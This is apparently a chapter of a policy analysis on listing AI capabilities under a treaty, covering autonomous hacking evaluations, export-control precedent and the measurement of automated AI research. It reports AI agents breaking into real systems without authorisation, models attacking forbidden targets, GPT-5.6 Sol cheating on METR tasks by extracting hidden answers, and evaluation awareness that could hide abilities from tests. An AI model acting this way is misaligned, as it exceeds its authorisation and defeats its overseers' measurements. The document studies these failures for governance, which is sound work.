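Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, which is the share it would complete over thousands of attempts. At a true rate of 7%, a model would complete three or more of ten attempts only about one time in forty. At 65%, it would complete three or fewer about as rarely. A score of 3 out of 10 therefore fits any true rate from about 7% to 65%, and a score of 6 out of 10 fits any from about 26% to 88%.

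The two intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, so both versions of Mythos Preview could have the same true success rate. A direct comparison is more informative than checking for overlap. Together, the two versions succeeded in nine of 20 runs. If they were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of those nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The doubling is therefore suggestive, and the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%.

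How much this matters depends on the wording of the entry. If the entry covers any model that can finish the range, one genuine success is enough. If it covers models that finish at least half their attempts, ten runs are nearly useless for models close to that threshold, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would finish at least five of them about half the time.

Attackers can also try more than once. A model with a true success rate of 7% has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent and failure has no consequences. Against a guarded network, the first failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the success rate of a single attempt matters more.

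More runs would be affordable. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security, so a hundred runs at that price would cost about $17,000. That is less than 1% of the cost of the laboratory trial in biology.

More runs do not help once a test has become too easy, though. AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in an estimate from November 2025. But only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell from them how much longer a task the model could manage. Zero Energy has the same problem after one use. A treaty that named a range in its schedule would need to have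 replacements ready.

### The "Critical" label and the real break-ins

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Twenty-five days later it named Astra its first model at the Critical level of its own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

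- It can find previously unknown flaws, and develop working attacks on them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Neither condition includes a number. Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A review committee would have to ask how many systems OpenAI tried, and whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many".

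*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model, and a treaty tier that depended on such labels would have the same flaw.

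AI agents also reached real systems without permission in 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into systems during security tests, and AISI had a separate incident. It had given agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to mirror the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they acted against real people and systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

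The incidents are better evidence than a simulation would be that AI agents can get into real systems. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because nobody designed them as measurements. They also concern whether a system stays within its instructions, which is separate from ability, since a very able system may do so and a mediocre one may not.

Test results on this second property conflict. In simulated tests where OpenAI had set traps, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But in AISI's own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, since the two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. A committee should record this property separately and not count good behaviour in a test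 as evidence that a capability is missing.

Deliberate misuse is the other kind of real-world evidence. Separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model wrote a convincing email or that it ran the whole operation. A proposer would need the investigators' findings before using these cases to support an entry on autonomous attack.

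### What a listing file should report

A file on this capability could be much more complete than one on biology or nuclear weapons. Like a biology file, it should state the version tested and the test conditions, which here include the starting access, the defences and any mistakes in the setup. The version matters because the two Mythos Preview scores came from systems with the same public name. The file should also include:

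- **Every run, including abandoned ones.** An infrastructure fault stopped one GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy. If the committee counted it as a failure, the score would be 11 of 12, and the interval would start at about 62% instead of 72%.
- **The budget and the spread of results.** AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (small units of text) on The Last Ones and expects that more would have helped. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, one press account gives a median of 15.4 hours and another a little over five, which may be the fastest run.
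- **A check for cheating.** AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so someone independent should read the records of successful runs.
- **Scores for other models on the same test**, especially the best published one, since that shows whether the ability is already available to everyone.

The British and American testing institutes published a useful template for such a file in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a Chinese model with others and gives 95% intervals for the scores. China might still want its own laboratory to repeat the tests. The public version of any file should leave out working attacks and unrepaired flaws, since members don't need them if they have the scores and test conditions.

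### Where the chemical tiers would put it

The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves Schedule 1 for chemicals with little or no use except those it prohibits, and distinguishes Schedules 2 and 3 partly by commercial volume. By those tests, skill at finding software flaws belongs in Schedule 3, the loosest, because every software company needs it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers used leading models to look for weaknesses in their own cloud systems. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports that, after attacks on American water systems, utilities used OpenAI's tools to review code and prepare repairs while the water kept running.

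If members gave this much weight to legitimate use, greater danger would not move the entry to a stricter schedule. A model that is better at finding flaws is more useful to both criminals and banks, so its legitimate market grows with the threat.

A narrower definition helps a little, because fewer people need a system that can take over a whole network by itself than need one that can check code. But companies hire penetration testers to take over their networks, with permission, to find out whether a criminal could. Plastics factories and weapons factories use phosgene in visibly different ways, whereas an authorised break-in can be technically identical to a criminal one. The difference is the owner's permission, which no test of the AI system can detect.

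Under Schedule 3, a government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical in a year, and inspectors can visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes. The AI equivalent might be reporting and occasional checks for companies that offer the capability on a large scale. That seems too little if a model could attack a hospital or a power company unaided.

Members could still choose Schedule 1, since they only have to take the guidelines into account. Schedule 1 duties would then confine the capability to a few declared sites, and most of the world's software companies would lose a tool they need to protect their customers. Neither schedule fits, because the chemical treaty uses a single scale for both how dangerous an item is and how many people have a good reason to use it.

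### The control on intrusion software

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, have already tried to list tools for breaking into computers. In December 2013 they added a control on "intrusion software". Companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had been selling spyware to governments, some of which used it against dissidents and journalists.

The members defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that either takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the systems for creating, operating and delivering this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Controlling the software might have made a traveller with an infected laptop an exporter. Most of the trouble came from the control on technology, which in export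 law includes technical information.

In May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to put the control into American law. It received almost 300 comments, many from security researchers and companies that had no connection with spyware. They had several objections:

- A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by sending the software's maker a working demonstration. If the maker was abroad, the researcher might need a licence to report the flaw.
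- A company might need a licence to discuss a flaw with its own foreign employees.
- People responding to an attack have to share samples across borders within hours, and licences take much longer.
- The proposal would have presumed against licences for products that exploit unknown flaws, although testers need such products to imitate serious attackers.

Some of these fears might have proved exaggerated, since officials said they did not intend to stop ordinary research. But the text did not say so, and researchers could not rely on an unwritten intention. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications, although such contests are held to get flaws repaired.

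The United States did not adopt the proposed rule and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the control on technology. They also narrowed the wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and excluded tools that only deliver updates authorised by the system's owner. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing. It allows many exports without an individual licence, but not if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the system owner's authorisation.

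The fix left the definition of intrusion software mostly unchanged. The members exempted certain activities, and the United States added a test of permission. An AI entry could include both from the start, which might avoid several years of damage to defensive work.

The precedent also shows that an export control may achieve little against the companies it was meant for, because it restrains them only as far as the licensing government wants it to. Italy applied the 2013 control but still gave Hacking Team a broad export licence, which it did not withdraw until 2016.

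### Other ways to set the tiers

**Autonomy** is one alternative basis for the tiers. An AI system that explains a flaw to a person would be in the lowest tier, one that carries out steps under direction in the middle, and one that completes an attack when given only a general goal at the top. Autonomy increases the danger because skilled attackers are scarce, and a system that needs no supervision lets one criminal attack many targets at once.

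The April version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs but completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so a person might have been able to take over where it stopped. A rule that counted only runs finished without human help would put it in the middle tier, although the model and a human together could be as dangerous as anything in the top tier. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker either. A sceptic would add that autonomy depends on the software around the model, which any user can improve, and that software companies want agents that work unsupervised for hours.

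Tiers could instead depend on **who has access**. OpenAI already does this through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. As of the end of November 2026, OpenAI described three levels. Ordinary users get standard safeguards, Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders fewer refusals on some models, and Daybreak Red covers more powerful models and advanced security testing. GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in medical devices can apply for Blue but not for Red, which is normally open only to approved organisations. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the researcher would therefore have the same safeguards as ordinary users, however good their record.

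A treaty could correct some of this by having national authorities approve individuals too. But governments would then be judging their own security services, which both defend networks and break into them. A rival would see little protection in a rule that gave the strongest systems to every government's hackers. An approved user may also sell the access or have it stolen.

**Safeguards** are a third possible basis for assigning tiers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly on 3 September despite the Critical label, relying on refusals, monitoring and limits on advanced cyber work, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If tiers depended on safeguards, the protected product would be in a lower tier than the same model without them. This would reward companies for adding safeguards and let most software developers keep using the model.

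The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, however, were taking part in an internal test. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. A tier assigned to the public product would therefore not have covered the version that broke in, so developers would need a separate, stricter classification for systems they run internally. Safeguards are also imperfect. In tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

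The same refusals can obstruct defenders. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that restrictive models slow security teams during live attacks, while attackers face no such limits. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, which sells security services, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates. If a treaty put models with stricter refusals in a lower tier, companies would have another reason to make their models refuse too much.

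The last option is to set the tier by **danger alone and license defenders** within it. The drug treaties treat morphine in a similar way. It is on Schedule I of the 1961 convention because of the risk of abuse, but medical exemptions allow hospitals everywhere to use it. An AI treaty could likewise put autonomous attack in a strict tier and license people who show that they have permission to test the systems concerned.

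If an attack takes down a hospital's computers on a Saturday night, its security contractor cannot wait until Monday for a licence. Even the NCSC's ordinary advice is to repair flaws within hours. The contractor would need a standing licence that requires it to record each client's permission and show inspectors the records later. Small software companies that only check their own code could have a general licence, which covers anyone who meets its conditions, without a separate application.

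Opponents would reply that a licence held by nearly every software company controls nothing. They could also cite morphine, which is in short supply at hospitals in many poor countries, partly because doctors and officials fear the rules. The first objection is weaker if the general licence covers only ordinary code checking and the ability to attack a whole network requires individual approval. The second is harder to answer, because a security team in a country with a slow or corrupt licensing office could lose its best tool while its attackers kept theirs.

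### If no tier can last

The sceptics' main argument, that open models soon catch up, applies to all four systems. AISI found that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

As with voice impersonation, a few months' delay could still justify a temporary strict tier. Defenders could spend those months using the capability to find and fix flaws in the systems that attackers will target later. The benefit depends on whether water companies and hospitals get access in time and have the staff to make repairs, since a model can find a thousand flaws in a week and a small utility may have one person to fix them.

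Setting the tier by danger and licensing defenders suits a temporary control best, because it does not rely on the false claim that the capability has few good uses. Members would have to agree on the exemptions beforehand. Wassenaar members took four years to fix their wording, and several generations of models would have been superseded in that time.

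## Automated AI research: listing a capability that is hard to measure

A test of autonomous hacking has a clear result, because the AI system either takes over the simulated network or fails. Nobody has a comparable test for automated AI research, meaning AI systems doing the work of building better AI. The companies that a listing would restrict also hold most of the evidence about this capability.

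In the extreme form of automated AI research, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and build its own successor without human help, and the successor would do the same. No leading developer claims to have such a system, but OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

People who want this capability controlled worry mainly about speed. If companies improve their models faster, AI that can help with weapons or hack autonomously will arrive sooner, and everyone else will have less time to prepare. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, and admits that it does not yet know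 how to reach full self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

The same systems could also do safety research, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for building them. How much they do depends on what their owners assign. In a sample week in July, safety research received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research done by AI itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company classified work as capability research when it served safety and capability equally, so the true safety shares may be higher.

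### Measurements from inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and did not reach AL5 in any area, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

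Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other work records. If the models overrated Claude's share of the work by the same amount every month, the upward trend would still be real. But the trend could be partly false if staff had started to describe their work differently. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up the project much if those tasks were not the ones holding it up.

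The pace of research would matter more for a treaty. Anthropic's August risk report found that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled its pace (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The company rated the risk as low, but was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

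METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The two findings conflict less than they seem to. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, still less than double. METR also included models that Anthropic finished after July.

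The 1.9 could be too high. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR's benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Other measures give much larger numbers. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

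A state that wanted a listing could cite the figure of 12, and a developer that opposed it could cite 1.5. Both figures are real, so an entry would have to specify which measure counts.

OpenAI's claim raises a similar problem. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and an AI system judged which tasks succeeded.

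### An outside check

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the best public test of the harder part of research. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

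The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When an AI reviewer criticised a paper, the agent added caveats instead of changing its approach. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

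The graders knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail. Still, the agents broke the conference's length limit and drew conclusions their data did not support, and a blind reviewer would probably have objected to both.

This result is consistent with OpenAI's claim about its research intern, because OpenAI described well-defined tasks and Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could decide what was worth doing. An entry on "carrying out AI experiments" might already cover today's models, but one on "conducting AI research" probably would not have covered Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since built more capable models that it has not released, so that second judgment may be out of date.

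### One model, three scores

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with an 11-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 11 hours, however long the model itself takes (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capability using METR's software tasks (METR 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The capability estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

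| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task without it. Counting it as success overstates the ability, because finding a leaked answer is not the skill the task was meant to measure. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

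The test had also nearly reached its ceiling before this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that earlier in 2026 METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Measuring longer horizons would require tasks that take skilled people weeks.

If a schedule listed any model with a horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be off the list under METR's usual method and on it under the other two. The parties would therefore have to agree on the scoring rule before the test. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This weight-of-evidence judgment is reasonable, but a state that distrusted OpenAI would have little reason to accept it.

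### When a model recognises the test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that knows it is being tested could behave better than usual or hide an ability. METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol had held back, and the model's cheating tended to raise its score. But according to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR had a similar concern about behaviour tests when it reviewed an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

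Evaluation awareness weakens evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability much more than evidence that it has one. Suppose a committee thinks a model is as likely to have the ability as not, and its test gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 5%. But if a model with the ability would recognise the test and hold back 40% of the time, that chance falls only to about 31%. If the test does find the ability, the chance that the model has it is about 92%, compared with 95% if models never held back.

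METR therefore warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Two facts reassured METR about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had found and reported the model's misconduct, and it had not trained the model to change its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A review committee should ask for the same information about misconduct and training. Records of ordinary use inside the company would also help, because a model is less likely to identify routine work as a test.

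### Who has to prove what

| Rule | Who holds the data | What happens if nobody can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer proves danger | Mostly the developer | The capability stays off the schedule |
| The developer must rebut a presumption | The developer, except for the fact that triggers the presumption | The listing stands once the trigger applies |
| The developer proves safety before going on | The developer, which also writes the argument | The developer has to stop |

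The first rule would require a proposing state to provide evidence that it cannot collect itself. The Stockholm Convention also requires evidence from the proposer first, and its precaution clauses lower the standard only at later stages. METR had more access to Anthropic than a foreign government is ever likely to get, yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from a committee bound to secrecy. Developers would also gain under the first rule by measuring and disclosing less.

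The second rule would work like the EU's presumption about large models, but it needs a trigger that outsiders can check. Anthropic's index would be a poor trigger because the company rates its own work. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change or ignore any threshold they cross without apparent harm. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

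A cruder trigger would be the amount of work AI agents do. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. Inspectors could check this figure against computing records. It is a poor measure of research, since an agent that fails all night counts as much as one that succeeds, but a developer could rebut the listing with evidence that its agents do only minor tasks. If the available tests were too weak to settle whether that was true, the listing would stand, giving the developer a reason to fund better tests.

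The third rule requires a **safety case**, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British law has required one for each offshore oil installation since the 1990s. METR has reviewed similar arguments by Anthropic since October 2025, starting with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

One of these reviews shows how the choice of rule can change the outcome. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this, because a staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its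 own tests. Under a strict safety-case rule, Anthropic would have had to stop until it wrote a better argument, even though METR accepted its conclusion. If the burden of proof had been on a proposing state, Anthropic could have continued.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The choice between these rules depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the capability is dangerous, C1 the cost of a needless listing and C2 the cost of a missed one. On average, a decision to list costs (1 − *p*) × C1, and a decision not to list costs *p* × C2. Listing is cheaper when *p* × C2 is greater than (1 − *p*) × C1, which simplifies to:

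*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The table applies this rule to two imaginary states, with costs in billions of dollars. Both states accept the committee's estimate that the probability of danger is 20%.

| | State with no large AI company | State with several |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless listing (C1) | 10 | 60 |
| Cost of a missed listing (C2) | 190 | 140 |
| Probability above which it should list | 5% | 30% |
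| Average cost of listing at 20% | 8 | 48 |
| Average cost of not listing at 20% | 38 | 28 |

The first state should vote for the listing and the second against it, although they agree on all the evidence. Another test would change a vote only if it moved the probability estimate below 5% or above 30%. The states would do better to discuss the losses they assign to each outcome, or to look for a less burdensome duty. Suppose a reporting duty would cause the second state a loss of 2 if it proved needless, and would otherwise avert a loss of 14, a tenth of what the state would lose without any duty. The second state should then accept the duty at any probability above 12.5%. With the same loss of 2 from a needless duty, the first state's threshold would be just under 10%. The estimate is above both thresholds, so both states should vote for reporting.

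The rule fails when a state assumes an extreme cost. If the second state thought that a missed listing would cost a million billion dollars, it should list at any probability above 0.006%. No committee can distinguish that from zero, so the state would list almost any imaginable danger. The treaty would need a minimum requirement, such as a plausible account of how the harm would happen and some evidence for each step. A state can also choose its costs to justify a vote it has already decided on. Requiring states to publish their costs before the committee announces its estimate would make this harder.

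### Objections to making developers prove safety

A safety case has to show only that the risk is acceptably low, as an oil company does without proving that a fire is impossible. It can also cover a limited use, such as agents that write code while people approve every training run. Critics can argue that the rule would in effect be a ban because nobody could prove safety, and METR itself thinks that ordinary tests before release cannot confirm that a model has not learned to evade monitoring. But a safety case does not require proof that a model is safe.

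Anthropic already collects some of the evidence such a case would need. In August a monitor checked every action of its research agents and blocked about one in 47,000, and staff reviewed about 50 of the most serious cases each week. These figures do not show what the monitor missed. There is also no record of AI systems building their successors, whereas oil companies have decades of accident records. For full self-improvement, the critics may be right that the rule would amount to a ban until somebody finds a way to make the case. Supporters may want that effect, but it should be stated openly in the treaty.

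A second worry is that the rule would protect the leading companies. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, and few small companies could write one or host reviewers for 11 weeks. A trigger based on agent work would exempt most of them. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents working at once, whereas each experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had a $3,000 model budget. Members could also pay for the reviews. A medium-sized company just above the trigger would still be at a disadvantage, especially if the leaders could keep using models they had built with automated research before the rule applied. The duties should therefore cover existing systems too.

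The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may not comply. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company alone would only change who leads, and that a pause would have to be verifiable and include several companies in several countries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Automated research is also easy to hide, because it involves no sale or export. If cheating meant a listing would avert only a quarter of the harm, the second state's loss from a missed listing would fall from 140 to 35, and its threshold would rise from 30% to 63%. The first state's threshold would rise only to about 17%, so it should still vote for the listing at 20%.

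A treaty that included the United States and China would answer part of this objection, since inspectors can count chips. But counting chips does not show whether people or AI agents direct the research that runs on the chips. Even a company that obeys may shift its work to whatever the rules still allow. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Its other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the drop. An entry should therefore cover research by all of a developer's models together. Inspectors would need internal records like those METR saw at Anthropic, which gave access voluntarily.
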